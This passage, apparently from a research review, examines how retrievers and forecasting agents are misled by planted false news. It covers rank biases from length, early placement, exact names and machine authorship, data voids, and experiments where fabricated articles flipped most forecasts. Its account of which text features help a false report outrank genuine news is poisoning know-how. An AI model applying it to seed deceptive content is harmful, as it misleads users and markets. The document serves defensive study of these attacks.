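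Retrievers built from large language models can lose most of those models' ability to tell true claims from false ones. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) tested 12 retrievers and rerankers alongside the language models they were built from. Each question offered one true sentence and three minimally altered false ones, so guessing would get 25 percent right. The original language models typically chose the true sentence 60 to 70 percent of the time. The retrievers chose it 25 to 35 percent of the time, even with instructions to find the factually correct sentence. The rerankers sometimes did better than the retrievers but stayed well below their original models.

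Wu and colleagues infer that training for similarity erodes factual knowledge. Part of the gap between the language models and the retrievers may come from the method, because they tested the language models by how probable each sentence was and the retrievers by how similar it was to the question. In a more direct test, they took questions that SFR-Embedding-Mistral, the best retriever, had answered correctly and had GPT-4.1 reword the true sentence to resemble the question less without changing its meaning. The retriever then chose the true sentence only about 30 percent of the time.

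New training methods might preserve more of this knowledge, which would help against claims that contradict well-established facts. But a false report about this morning's earnings contradicts nothing a model could have learned in training. To reject it, a system would need other evidence, such as the company's own filing or the publisher's identity, and neither BM25 nor cosine similarity uses such evidence.

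## Features of wording and form that raise a text's rank

Two texts that make the same claim about Orvane can get different scores, because a retriever's score also depends on the text's length, where the matching words appear, which names it uses and sometimes whether a person or a machine wrote it. Anyone who invents a report can choose these features.

### Short texts, early answers and exact names

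Fayyaz and colleagues measured four such effects with pairs of documents that differ in a single feature. They started from Re-DocRED, a dataset in which people marked the relations stated in Wikipedia articles, such as where a person studied, and the sentences that contain them. They used a template to turn each relation into a question and kept only the questions whose answer appears in a single sentence. They could then move that sentence, cut the text around it or swap a name, knowing that the answer was still there.

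Each comparison used 250 questions and produced a t-statistic:

t = d / (s / √250)

Here d is the average difference between the two documents' scores and s is the standard deviation of those differences. A t above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to be due to chance. A t of 16 means the average difference is about one standard deviation.

Fayyaz and colleagues found that the answer sentence alone scored higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of the article. They suggest that unrelated sentences dilute the useful one in the document's embedding. Moving the answer sentence away from the start of the document also lowered the document's score in every retriever they tested.

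Documents scored much higher when they called a subject by the same name as the question did. When the question used a short name, such as "US", documents with that name outscored documents with the long one, such as "United States" (t = 14.4 for Contriever-MSMARCO and 16.6 for Dragon+). Repeating the subject's name in later sentences also raised the score, but had a smaller effect.

Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) ran the same kinds of comparison in *Masking or Mitigating?*, using 200 pairs for each. The average t-statistic across six retrievers was 15.6 for length, 5.3 for position and 5.2 for repetition.

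BM25 is designed to score a passage higher for containing the exact names in the query, repeating them and being short. If the average passage has 220 words, then with the usual settings one mention of "Orvane" in a 40-word post scores 1.5 times as high as one mention in a 220-word passage. The longer passage would need three mentions to outscore the post. The position of the name within the passage does not affect the score.

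Newer dense retrievers may behave differently from these older ones. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) moved the relevant evidence through ten positions in a document and compared several ways of training the same base models. With one way of training ModernBERT-base, the average similarity fell from 0.658 at the first position to 0.637 at the last, while with another it varied by 0.002. One version of Qwen3-0.6B scored evidence near the end higher than evidence at the start (0.537 against 0.516). Position bias depends heavily on training, so in some systems, putting a claim early may not help a false report rank higher.

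### Several features at once

Fayyaz and colleagues also tested these features together, using pairs of documents. One document in each pair was short, repeated the subject's name at the start and did not contain the answer. The other contained the answer sentence, surrounded by eight sentences from an unrelated article. Six dense retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4 to 2.4 percent of pairs. Two systems that need more computation did little better. ColBERTv2, which compares query and document word by word, scored it higher in 7.6 percent of pairs, and ReasonIR-8B, a larger retriever from 2025, did so in 8.0 percent.

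Real articles rarely bury their one relevant sentence this badly, so these figures describe a worst case.

Fayyaz and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the true answer with a plausible wrong one, and added this false answer to the short document. Five of the six retrievers ranked this document first in every pair, and the sixth, the original Contriever, did so in 98.8 percent of pairs. They report that language models performed 34 percent worse with the false document than with none. With the true document, GPT-4o-mini answered 88.0 percent of questions correctly and GPT-4o 93.6 percent. Both models have since been superseded, and each saw only one document, whereas most agents see more.

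The false document in this test was short and on topic, while the true one was long and mostly irrelevant. A short, on-topic document with the true answer might have ranked just as high, but Fayyaz and colleagues did not include one. Their result shows how much form can matter, but not whether good form helps false texts more than true ones.

Many systems reword a question before searching, which might weaken these effects. When Goyal and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B reword each query, the average t across all four features fell from 8.7 to 4.0. Length still had the largest effect, at 6.6. But t can fall because the differences between scores become more variable, even if the average difference stays the same, and they found that simple rewording lowered t in this way. A short text may therefore keep much of its average advantage but benefit less reliably. Rewording failed when several features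 occurred together.

### Text written by machines

Source bias is the tendency of some retrievers to rank machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. Dai and colleagues named it in 2024. In the usual experiment, a language model rewrites human passages without changing their meaning, and both versions go into the corpus. Xion and Nejdl reproduced the original finding in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), using passages rewritten by Llama-2.

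On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, the retriever ANCE put a relevant human passage first for 15.3 percent of queries and a relevant rewritten passage first for 24.7 percent. For TAS-B, another retriever, the figures were 20.0 and 31.7 percent. The gap was smaller on NQ320K, a collection of general questions, where TAS-B put human passages first for 25.7 percent of queries and rewritten ones first for 27.6 percent.

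Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation relies on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of n words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(w))

where p(w) is the probability that the model gave to each word w in its context. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their own text usually has a low perplexity. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, measured this on FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers. With Qwen3-8B as the measuring model, the human passages averaged 31.1 and the Llama-2 rewrites 17.8.

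### The case for perplexity

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, argue that retrievers give predictable text higher scores, and that this causes source bias. They had Llama-2 rewrite the same passages at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Rewrites at lower temperatures had lower perplexity, meaning they were more predictable, and the retriever ANCE gave them higher scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets.

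They also estimated the effect of perplexity with a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a passage's perplexity from whether a human or a machine wrote it, and the second predicts the retriever's score from that predicted perplexity. With only two kinds of author, the estimate essentially reduces to

effect = (machine score − human score) / (machine perplexity − human perplexity)

where each term is an average. A negative effect means that higher perplexity lowers the score. They tested six retrievers on three datasets, and 10 of the 18 estimates were statistically significant, all of them negative. Contriever had a significant effect on only one dataset. Wang, Dai and colleagues themselves describe the effect as relatively weak.

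The formula attributes the whole difference in scores to perplexity. This is correct only if rewriting changes nothing else that affects the score, which is doubtful. The FiQA rewrites, for example, were 19 percent shorter than the originals, and shorter texts tend to score higher.

Wang, Dai and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about models such as BERT, which first learn to guess hidden words and later learn to match queries with documents. Under three simplifying assumptions, a change to a text's embedding that makes the text more predictable also raises its relevance score. One assumption is that training for search does not disturb the link between the embedding and the component that guesses words.

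### The case for training

Xion and Nejdl noticed that every retriever in the original finding had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with passages marked as relevant. Contriever is available with and without this training, so they compared the two versions. The table shows the share of queries for which each kind of passage ranked first.

| Collection | Version of Contriever | Human passage first | Rewritten passage first |
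|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Before MS MARCO | 27.7% | 22.7% |
| SciFact | After MS MARCO | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| NQ320K | Before MS MARCO | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| NQ320K | After MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |

Training on other data had even larger effects. After training on the human-written passages of NQ320K, Contriever ranked human-written passages first for 41.7 percent of queries and rewritten ones first for 14.6 percent. After training on the rewritten passages instead, it ranked human-written ones first for 22.1 percent and rewritten ones first for 36.7 percent.

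The other models that Xion and Nejdl trained on MS MARCO are weaker evidence. Before this training, one version of AugTriever, a retriever that learns from automatically generated queries, ranked rewritten passages far higher than human ones on NQ320K. Afterward, it ranked human passages slightly higher. The training also made it much worse at searching. On SciFact, the share of queries for which it ranked a relevant passage first fell from 46 percent to about 10 percent.

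Huang and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 13 retrievers on 14 collections. They subtracted the machine-written share of the top five places from the human-written share, giving higher places more weight. A value of −0.2 means machine-written passages hold about 60 percent of the weighted places. The five retrievers trained specifically on relevance labels scored below zero on every collection, and between −0.16 and −0.22 on FiQA.

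Other retrievers showed no consistent bias. Among general-purpose embedding models on FiQA, BGE scored −0.15, E5 −0.12 and GTE −0.05, while M3E scored +0.10 and BCE +0.41, so the last two ranked human text higher. Whether machine-written financial text has any advantage may therefore depend on the embedding model. Choosing a model without the bias can reduce accuracy, however, because DRAGON, the most accurate retriever on FiQA in this comparison, was biased.

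To isolate the effect of training, Huang and colleagues took three retrievers that had learned without relevance labels and trained them on MS MARCO. All three moved towards machine-written text on FiQA:

| Retriever | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | −0.068 | −0.215 |
| E5 (unsupervised) | −0.052 | −0.212 |
| SimCSE | +0.210 | −0.189 |

They attribute the shift to the training examples. In MS MARCO, the passages marked as relevant are on average more predictable than the rest, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Rewritten passages are also more predictable than human ones, by about 0.3. A retriever that learns to separate relevant passages from the others can therefore pick up features that machine-written text shares.

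A further experiment supports this. The average bias was about −0.10 when the irrelevant training examples were drawn from the whole collection, but only −0.02 when they were passages marked as relevant to other questions, which made the relevant and irrelevant examples similar in quality. This change also altered the difficulty of the training, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of quality.

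### How much perplexity explains

The two 2026 studies agree that training matters but differ on perplexity, which Xion and Nejdl reject as an explanation. For each human passage and its rewrite, they checked whether the version with lower perplexity also got the higher relevance score. Chance would give 50 percent agreement. For Contriever on SciFact, agreement was 42.2 percent before MS MARCO training and 46.1 percent afterwards.

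*Perplexity-Trap* measured perplexity by attaching BERT's word-prediction component to the retriever's encoder. This measurement would be unreliable if training for search had disturbed the link between the two. The paper's mathematical argument also assumes that the link is intact, so a disturbed link would undermine that argument too.

Huang and colleagues treat perplexity as one of several learned cues. Across about 57.6 million query–passage pairs, its correlation with the scores of the five relevance-trained retrievers was between −0.021 and −0.033, so it accounts for at most about 0.1 percent of the variation in scores. The correlation of −0.8 in the temperature experiment is compatible with this, because averaging over many passages removes most of the other differences between them, and a weak effect then produces a strong correlation.

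Wang, Dai and colleagues had proposed adjusting each score for perplexity. Huang and colleagues also tested this correction and found that it left about 65 percent of the source bias. Perplexity therefore probably contributes a little to the bias, but retrievers clearly learn other features from relevance labels.

A text's length may affect its rank. When Huang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write new versions that were longer than the human originals, the average bias of the five relevance-trained retrievers on FiQA shrank from −0.19 to −0.12. Length might account for about a third of the bias there, but the longer versions also came from a different language model, which could also have changed the result.

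### What this means for false news

Suppose somebody publishes a 40-word post that opens with "Orvane has lost its largest customer", and a newspaper then investigates and publishes 900 words, including the company's history, two analysts' doubts and a denial. When an agent searches for "Orvane largest customer", the post has several ranking advantages over the article. It is short, its first sentence contains every word of the query, and it contains little else. It also repeats the exact words where the newspaper may write "the chip maker" or "a key buyer".

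The newspaper's disadvantage is smaller in systems that split articles into passages. If passages are 220 words long, the post competes with the article's opening passage, where news reports usually put their main claim, rather than with all 900 words. The passage with the denial may rank lower, particularly if it refers to Orvane only as "the company".

Genuine news can also be written in a form that raises its rank. A news agency's one-line alert that Orvane has kept its customer would be as short and direct as the false post. But early in the morning that alert may not exist yet, and careful reports take time to write.

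Source bias helps a false text only if that text is machine-written and the genuine news it competes with is not. It gives a machine-written hoax no advantage over machine-written press releases, for example. The FiQA results may also overstate the effect for news. FiQA's human-written passages were far less predictable than those in most of the other collections, where average perplexity was between about 8 and 19. Edited news is probably closer to those collections, so the gap between human and machine text would be smaller.

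Nor do these experiments establish whether favourable form helps false text more than equally fluent true text. The source-bias studies compare passages with the same meaning, so both versions are equally true. A direct test would need four texts on each question: a true and a false claim, each in a short, direct version and in a long, careful one. The quantity of interest is

(short false − long false) − (short true − long true)

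where each term is the text's score. Given that similarity scores do not register whether a claim is true, this difference should be close to zero for breaking news. False texts could still gain more in practice if their publishers use the favourable form more often than careful reporters do. To find out, researchers would have to compare the length, wording and openings of false and genuine articles in a real news archive.

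## Competition from other documents and the relevance filter

Most retrieval systems give the agent a fixed number of passages, such as the five highest-scoring ones, even if nothing in the corpus matches the query well. Whether a false report is included depends on how many other documents score higher, so its chances depend on the rest of the corpus as well as its own wording.

Suppose a false report about Orvane competes with N genuine passages, and each has a 2 percent chance of outscoring it for a given query. If these chances are independent, the probability that fewer than five passages outscore it is

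P(top five) = Σ C(N, j) × 0.02^j × 0.98^(N − j), for j from 0 to 4

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j passages from N.

| Genuine passages | Chance that the false report is in the top five |
|---|---|
| 50 | over 99% |
| 250 | 44% |
| 500 | 3% |

Passages on the same subject resemble each other, so their chances are not independent, and the true decline would be less steep. Still, the same hoax could easily reach an agent that follows a small supplier but almost never reach one that follows a famous company.

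### Data voids

*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines a data void as a search for which the relevant material is limited, absent or deeply problematic. For example, a search for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people, returned mostly pages that weather and property services generate automatically for every town. Golebiewski and boyd judged that someone could get a new page into the first results fairly easily.

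A void can also open suddenly. Few people had searched for the Texas town of Sutherland Springs before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, Twitter and Reddit users had linked the town and the gunman to Antifa, a left-wing movement, while little reliable text about either existed. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search pages cut off the attribution.

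In their 2019 edition, Golebiewski and boyd list five types of data void. One is outdated terms that people still search for after reliable publishers have stopped using them.

The seven o'clock report about Orvane's lost customer would benefit from a breaking-news void, because reporters have not yet written about the claim. Small companies get little coverage all year. Even at a famous company, a fabricated event creates a narrow void, because nobody else writes about it until somebody denies it. General articles about Orvane still compete for the five places, but they match a query about a lost customer less closely than the false report does.

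### Missing coverage or deliberate seeding

Researchers have argued about data voids most directly in the case of the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread, according to The Decoder. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33 percent of the time. They concluded that the network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024, was deliberately writing for chatbots rather than people. Others call this tactic LLM grooming.

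In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested that conclusion against a simpler one, that chatbots cite the network when they find little else. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, all since superseded. They asked each question in four separate sessions in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Four did both, citing the Pravda site as support for the claim.

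If seeding had worked broadly, they reasoned, citations should appear for all kinds of question. They appeared only for narrow ones:

| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Detailed claims found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

This pattern fits data voids, but the 34 citations are weaker evidence than 34 independent observations would be. An appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), shows that they all came from five questions, and that only one chatbot cited the network for each question. For three of the questions, Copilot cited the network in all eight sessions. Repeated sessions therefore add little, and the sample is closer to five observations. If the kind of question made no difference, five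 questions picked at random from the 13 would all be narrow ones about 20 percent of the time.

Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited the network, and Grok-2 gave the other six. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini never cited it, although the same coverage was missing for all four chatbots. A gap in coverage is evidently not enough to explain the citations, and the chatbot's search system must matter too. Gemini also gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. None of those 14 included a Pravda link, so most of the wrong answers in this study cannot be traced to the network's pages.

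The seeding of false texts and a lack of other coverage can work together. Writers at Lawfare argue that false narratives exploit data voids, or gaps in coverage, once fringe outlets have repeated the narratives widely enough. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting these voids deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could do so but doubt that Pravda does, because its sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Even without such targeting, a Pravda page ranks high if it matches the question and few other pages do.

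The gap between 33 and 5 percent probably comes more from the methods than from the chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its coding rules, for choosing obscure questions meant to get past safety filters, and for including in its count some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. Their small set of plain yes-or-no questions may understate the problem.

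NewsGuard's results also vary with the claims it picks each month. Its fail rate, which counts refusals as well as false answers, fell from 40 percent in June 2025 to 25 percent in July (*AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025). In its June report, NewsGuard (2025) blamed the fail rate on fast-moving events for which reliable information was scarce or late, which is close to the data-void explanation.

Web search seems to have had mixed effects. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of false answers rose from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent in August 2025. Over the same period, chatbots gained web search and their refusals fell from 31 percent to zero. Among questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26 to 35 percent, so roughly half of the overall increase came from answering questions they would earlier have declined.

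In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude 30 questions about 15 false narratives for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). These more recent products debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results did. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

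None of these audits observed retrieval directly. A chatbot can retrieve a page without citing it, so citation rates are at best a rough guide to how often it retrieves a page.

### What reaches the index

A genuine article can compete with a false one only if a crawler has copied it, and reliable publishers increasingly block crawlers. They do this with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may copy which pages. Crawlers don't have to obey the file, but the major AI crawlers generally do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the files of 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the reputable sites, 60.0 percent barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had been 23 percent in September 2023.

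In the Orvane calculation, losing half of 500 genuine passages would raise the false report's chance of reaching the top five from 3 to 44 percent. The real effect is probably smaller, because some of the barred crawlers collect training data rather than pages for live search, and a broker's licensed news feed does not depend on robots.txt. But Lu and Zhang used Common Crawl's news archive, and 40 to 50 percent of the reputable sites barred its crawler, CCBot. Their corpus may therefore contain less news from reputable sites than a commercial service would supply.

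Duplicates can also crowd out other documents. If a search returns five results and the system does not remove copies, five sites carrying the same text can fill all five places. NewsGuard told Axios that the Pravda sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers (*Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025).

Copies of genuine news can also keep a false text out of the agent's results. Suppose fifty local papers reprint a news agency's report on Orvane, and five of the copies rank just above the hoax. If the agent reads only the top five results, it reads the same report five times and never sees the hoax. Removing the duplicates would move the hoax up to second. Lu and Zhang removed duplicates only when they shared a web address, so reprints on different sites stayed in their corpus.

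### Rerankers and recent dates

Some systems ask a language model to rerank the initial search results, and these models tend to move passages with recent dates up the list. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested seven models, all since superseded: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes of LLaMA 3 and two of Qwen2.5. Each model first reranked 100 passages per query. Fang and colleagues then gave each passage an invented publication date, starting with 1926 for the top passage and adding a year for each one below it, up to 2025 for the last, and had the model rerank the list again.

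The average date in the top ten moved forward by 0.8 years (Qwen2.5-72B) to 4.8 years (LLaMA3-8B), depending on the model and the collection. The dates were one year apart, so a shift of 4.8 years means the new top ten came from positions 4.8 places lower on average. Reversing the whole list would have shifted the average by 90 years, so the typical effect was modest, though individual passages sometimes moved by up to 95 places.

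This design exaggerates the preference somewhat. The top ten started with the oldest possible dates, so any reshuffling would make it newer, even if the model ignored the dates.

Fang and colleagues also gave four of the models pairs of passages that human judges had found equally relevant. They then added a date of 1980 to the passage the model had preferred and a date of 2025 to the other. Between 9 percent (Qwen2.5-72B) and 25 percent (LLaMA3-8B) of the preferences reversed. Adding any text can change a model's choice, so the test would be stronger if it also included a comparison in which the preferred passage got the newer date.

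Traders often have good reason to want the latest news, so a preference for recent dates is partly useful. It would favor the false report at seven in the morning, when the genuine articles are from the day before, and Orvane's denial at nine. But these experiments used gaps of a year or more, and the effect of a two-hour gap is unknown. Nobody checks the dates on crawled articles, so a publisher can gain the same advantage by redating an old text.

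### Planted articles in a news archive

Lu and Zhang ran the most detailed test of how planted articles compete with genuine news. They took 500 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions. Most came from the betting market Polymarket, and the answer was yes for 15 percent. The crawler had collected 17.4 million articles, and for each question the forecaster could search only those collected in the 60 days before the forecast date.

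Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the false articles, each 350 to 500 words long and supporting a chosen answer. The model received the forecasting question and its background, so this test, like Zhang and Stadie's, assumes a publisher who knows the question. Lu and Zhang added the articles directly to the corpus, so their results don't account for the chance that a crawler would miss an article.

In the first control, running the standard forecaster twice without planted articles changed its probability by 0.06 on average and moved 12 percent of the relevant forecasts across 0.5. The second control was a placebo of five planted articles per question that gave equal weight to both answers. The table compares these with five false articles that supported "yes". A forecast counts as flipped if it started below 0.5 and ended above it.

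| Forecaster | Average change, placebo | Average change, false articles | Flipped, placebo | Flipped, false articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Qwen2.5-7B) | +0.04 | +0.22 | 30% | 74% |
| Cautious (Qwen2.5-7B) | +0.07 | +0.29 | 23% | 77% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | +0.03 | +0.16 | 32% | 76% |

Even the balanced articles used as a placebo flipped two to three forecasts in ten, so the raw figures overstate the effect of the false claims. But the placebo articles were not entirely neutral. One sample article, on whether the cryptocurrency issuer Tether would become insolvent, described subpoenas and missed reserve requirements. Subtracting the effect of such articles may also remove some of the effect of the false claims.

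These forecasters were also inaccurate. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. The standard forecaster scored 0.250 without any planted articles, the same as answering 0.5 to every question. It scored 0.159 without retrieval, and answering 0.15 every time would have scored 0.127. False articles supporting "no" improved its score to 0.217 because most answers were no.

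In the Tether example, the standard forecaster's probability of insolvency rose from 0.15 to 0.95 after it read five false articles. The betting market's probability had been 0.09. If Tether had really filed for bankruptcy, as one of the articles claimed, thousands of genuine reports would have followed within hours. Their absence was evidence against the claim, but the forecaster saw only the articles its search had returned.

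### Number, rank and share of the context

For the standard forecaster, the effect grew with the number of false articles, but each additional article added less:

| False articles planted | Forecasts flipped | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | +0.13 |
| 3 | 70% | not given |
| 5 | 74% | +0.22 |
| 10 | 89% | +0.27 |

The 56 percent for a single article has no matching placebo, since the placebo runs always used five articles.

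Lu and Zhang report that the search retrieved the injected articles for 84 percent of question–article pairs. Zhang and Stadie's single search found their fabricated article in only about 15 to 17 percent of runs. Among other differences, Lu and Zhang's forecasters retrieve twenty articles instead of five and search with six queries, which gives a false text more chances to be retrieved.

The forecast also rose more when a false article ranked higher. With five false articles planted, it rose by 0.26 on average when one of them ranked first, by 0.08 when the best of them ranked between 7 and 20, and by almost nothing when the search returned none. But Lu and Zhang did not set the ranks. A false article is more likely to rank first on a question with little genuine coverage, where the model also has less evidence against the claim. The difference between 0.26 and 0.08 therefore probably reflects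 both rank and the data void.

The share of false articles among those the forecaster kept had a similar relationship with the forecast. When at least three-quarters of the kept articles were false, the forecast rose by 0.39 on average.

### Why a stricter filter did not help

Lu and Zhang's filter scores relevance on a six-point scale. The false articles averaged 5.8 and the genuine ones 3.4, which is unsurprising because the false articles were written to fit the question.

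The standard forecaster keeps up to ten articles rated 4 or higher, and the cautious one keeps up to five rated 5 or higher. Raising the cutoff from 4 to 5 removes at most 10 percent of the false articles, because their ratings average 5.8 out of 6 and each one removed is at least 2 points below the maximum. Genuine articles average below 4, and the higher cutoff removes many of those that passed the lower one.

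The standard forecaster kept an average of 4.1 false articles and the cautious one 3.7. If both had filled all their places, the shares would be

4.1 / 10 = 41 percent and 3.7 / 5 = 74 percent

The number of false articles would have fallen by a tenth, while the number of genuine ones fell by almost four-fifths, from 5.9 to 1.3.

However, ten and five are the most articles the two forecasters could keep. Another of Lu and Zhang's experiments implies that the standard forecaster usually kept only about six, in which case about 68 percent of its articles were false. The cautious forecaster's share was at least 74 percent, and higher if it also kept fewer than its maximum. The stricter filter probably increased the share of false text, but by less than the rise from 41 to 74 percent suggests.

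The cautious forecaster was also somewhat more vulnerable. After subtracting the placebo, five false articles raised its forecasts by 0.22, compared with 0.18 for the standard forecaster. Lu and Zhang attribute this to the filter, but the two forecasters also had different instructions. The cautious one was told to stay near the base rate, the usual frequency of "yes", unless reports described concrete, confirmed developments. This made it more accurate on genuine news, with a Brier score of 0.184. But fabricated articles present their events as concrete and confirmed, so the instruction may have made the model give them more weight.

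## How an agent's own searches change its exposure

A system that searches once reads only the passages that best match one query. Many agents write several queries, read the results and then search again. An agent asked about Orvane's share price might search for its earnings, read that one customer provides a third of its revenue, and then search for news about that customer. Each query produces a new ranking, so a false report that ranks fortieth for "Orvane earnings" may rank first for "Orvane largest customer".

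### How exposure grows with the number of searches

If each search has a probability p of finding a false text, and the searches are independent, the probability that at least one of n searches finds it is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent's searches on the same question are not independent. They share the company's name and much of their vocabulary, so they tend to return the same passages. Some questions also have so little genuine news that almost any search finds the false text, while others have so much that no search finds it.

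The table shows how much variation between questions can matter. In both columns, a single search finds the text 17 percent of the time on average. In the first column, every search has a 17 percent chance, whatever the question. In the second, each search has an 85 percent chance on a fifth of the questions and no chance on the rest.

| Searches | Same chance on every question | Chance concentrated on a fifth of questions |
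|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 31% | 20% |
| 5 | 61% | 20% |
| 10 | 84% | 20% |
| 20 | 98% | 20% |

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured this overlap on the web. Deep-research agents run many searches and then write a report with citations. Three open systems (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) answered 176 questions in 11 topic groups, and 17 to 23 percent of the URLs they retrieved were for pages where users can post, such as Reddit threads. The systems retrieved a few of these pages repeatedly. For example, OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in one group.

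Zhang and colleagues then simulated adding a short text to a single recurring page, without changing the live web. The added text reached the agent in 57 to 76 percent of runs on a topic, and the publisher did not need to guess any query. They chose the page because it recurred, so text on a typical page would reach the agent far less often.

### One fabricated article and eight forecasting systems

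Zhang and Stadie ran systems that search once and systems that search many times on the same archives, with the same fabricated articles. Each archive held two weeks of genuine news. The systems used four archives of financial news, ending on dates between 27 February and 31 July 2026, to answer 183 stock questions. Each question was about one company's return over one or five days, its return after an economic event, or the gap between two companies' returns. The systems used five other archives, of general, sports, political and economic news, to answer 308 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench and the betting markets Polymarket and Kalshi.

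Language models outside the test, mainly Cohere's Command A and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote one article per question. The stock articles reported an invented event but no price or forecast. The prediction-market articles could include figures and invented sources, but not the outcome. An article was kept only if a web search found no real report of the event, and a person reviewed every article. The stock articles also had to move the forecast of another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in the intended direction, so the stock results cover only articles that had already shifted one model's forecast.

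The eight systems search in different ways:

- Five produce one forecast from a handful of passages. One uses dense retrieval and one uses the hybrid configuration described earlier, which combines BM25, dense retrieval and a reranker. The third merges the results of three queries, the fourth alternates between searching and reasoning for up to three rounds, and the fifth drops passages that the model grades as incorrect.
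- One runs the hybrid system eight times and reports the median forecast.
- In the AIA Forecaster, each of ten agents runs up to six searches and reads five passages per search. A supervisor model can run three more searches, and it replaces the agents' average with its own forecast only if its confidence is high.
- In the system that xAI, the developer of Grok, entered in ForecastBench, eight separate runs each make up to six searches, and the system reports their average.

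The last two are rebuilt versions of commercial systems, and they run hybrid search over the archive instead of searching the web. Most experiments used Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash. The Grok system used Grok 4.20, and some tests added Claude Sonnet 5.

### How often each system found the article

Among the five simpler systems, the hybrid one found the article in 15 percent of runs on stock questions, and the other four found it in 2 to 4 percent. The system that wrote three queries found it only slightly more often than dense retrieval alone (4 percent against 2 percent), probably because it still kept only five passages, and extra queries raise exposure only if the agent reads what they return.

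The two commercial designs read much more. On the 60 stock questions that all three systems answered with their own searches, the Grok system found the article in 90 percent of runs, the AIA Forecaster in 88 percent, and a single hybrid search in 17 percent. On another 37 stocks from ForecastBench, with a seven-day horizon, the commercial designs found it in 95 percent of runs and the single-search systems in 4 percent.

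Each agent in these designs had about 22 passages in its context. At five passages per search, that implies four or five searches per agent, or more than forty per run of the AIA Forecaster. If each search had an independent 17 percent chance of finding the article, forty searches would find it in more than 99.9 percent of runs. The measured rate was 88 percent, which would take only about 11 independent searches, so many of the searches probably overlapped.

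A related test varied the articles instead of the queries. Adding seven paraphrases of the article to the archive raised the hybrid system's exposure only from 21 to 28 percent, because similar copies match the same queries. Four articles that covered the same invented story from different angles raised it from 25 to 59 percent, not far below the 68 percent expected if each article had an independent 25 percent chance of being found. The result for the four articles comes from only 44 questions.

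The archives held only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages, so ten agents reading 22 passages each could cover up to 7 percent of a 3,000-passage archive in one run. Agents searching the live web read a far smaller share of it, so their exposure could be much lower. Zhang and Stadie limit their figures to this archive.

However, high exposure does not require a small corpus, because Lu and Zhang's forecasters found 84 percent of the planted articles in a far larger one. Retrieving twenty articles instead of five cannot be the whole explanation, since the highest-ranked planted article had an average rank of 3.4 and would often have been in the top five. The retriever cannot explain it either, since the forecasters used dense retrieval, which found only 2 percent in Zhang and Stadie's archives. The questions and the way the articles were written also differed. Isolating the effect of the number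 of results would require a test that varies that number on a single archive.

### Why exposure times influence gives the wrong answer

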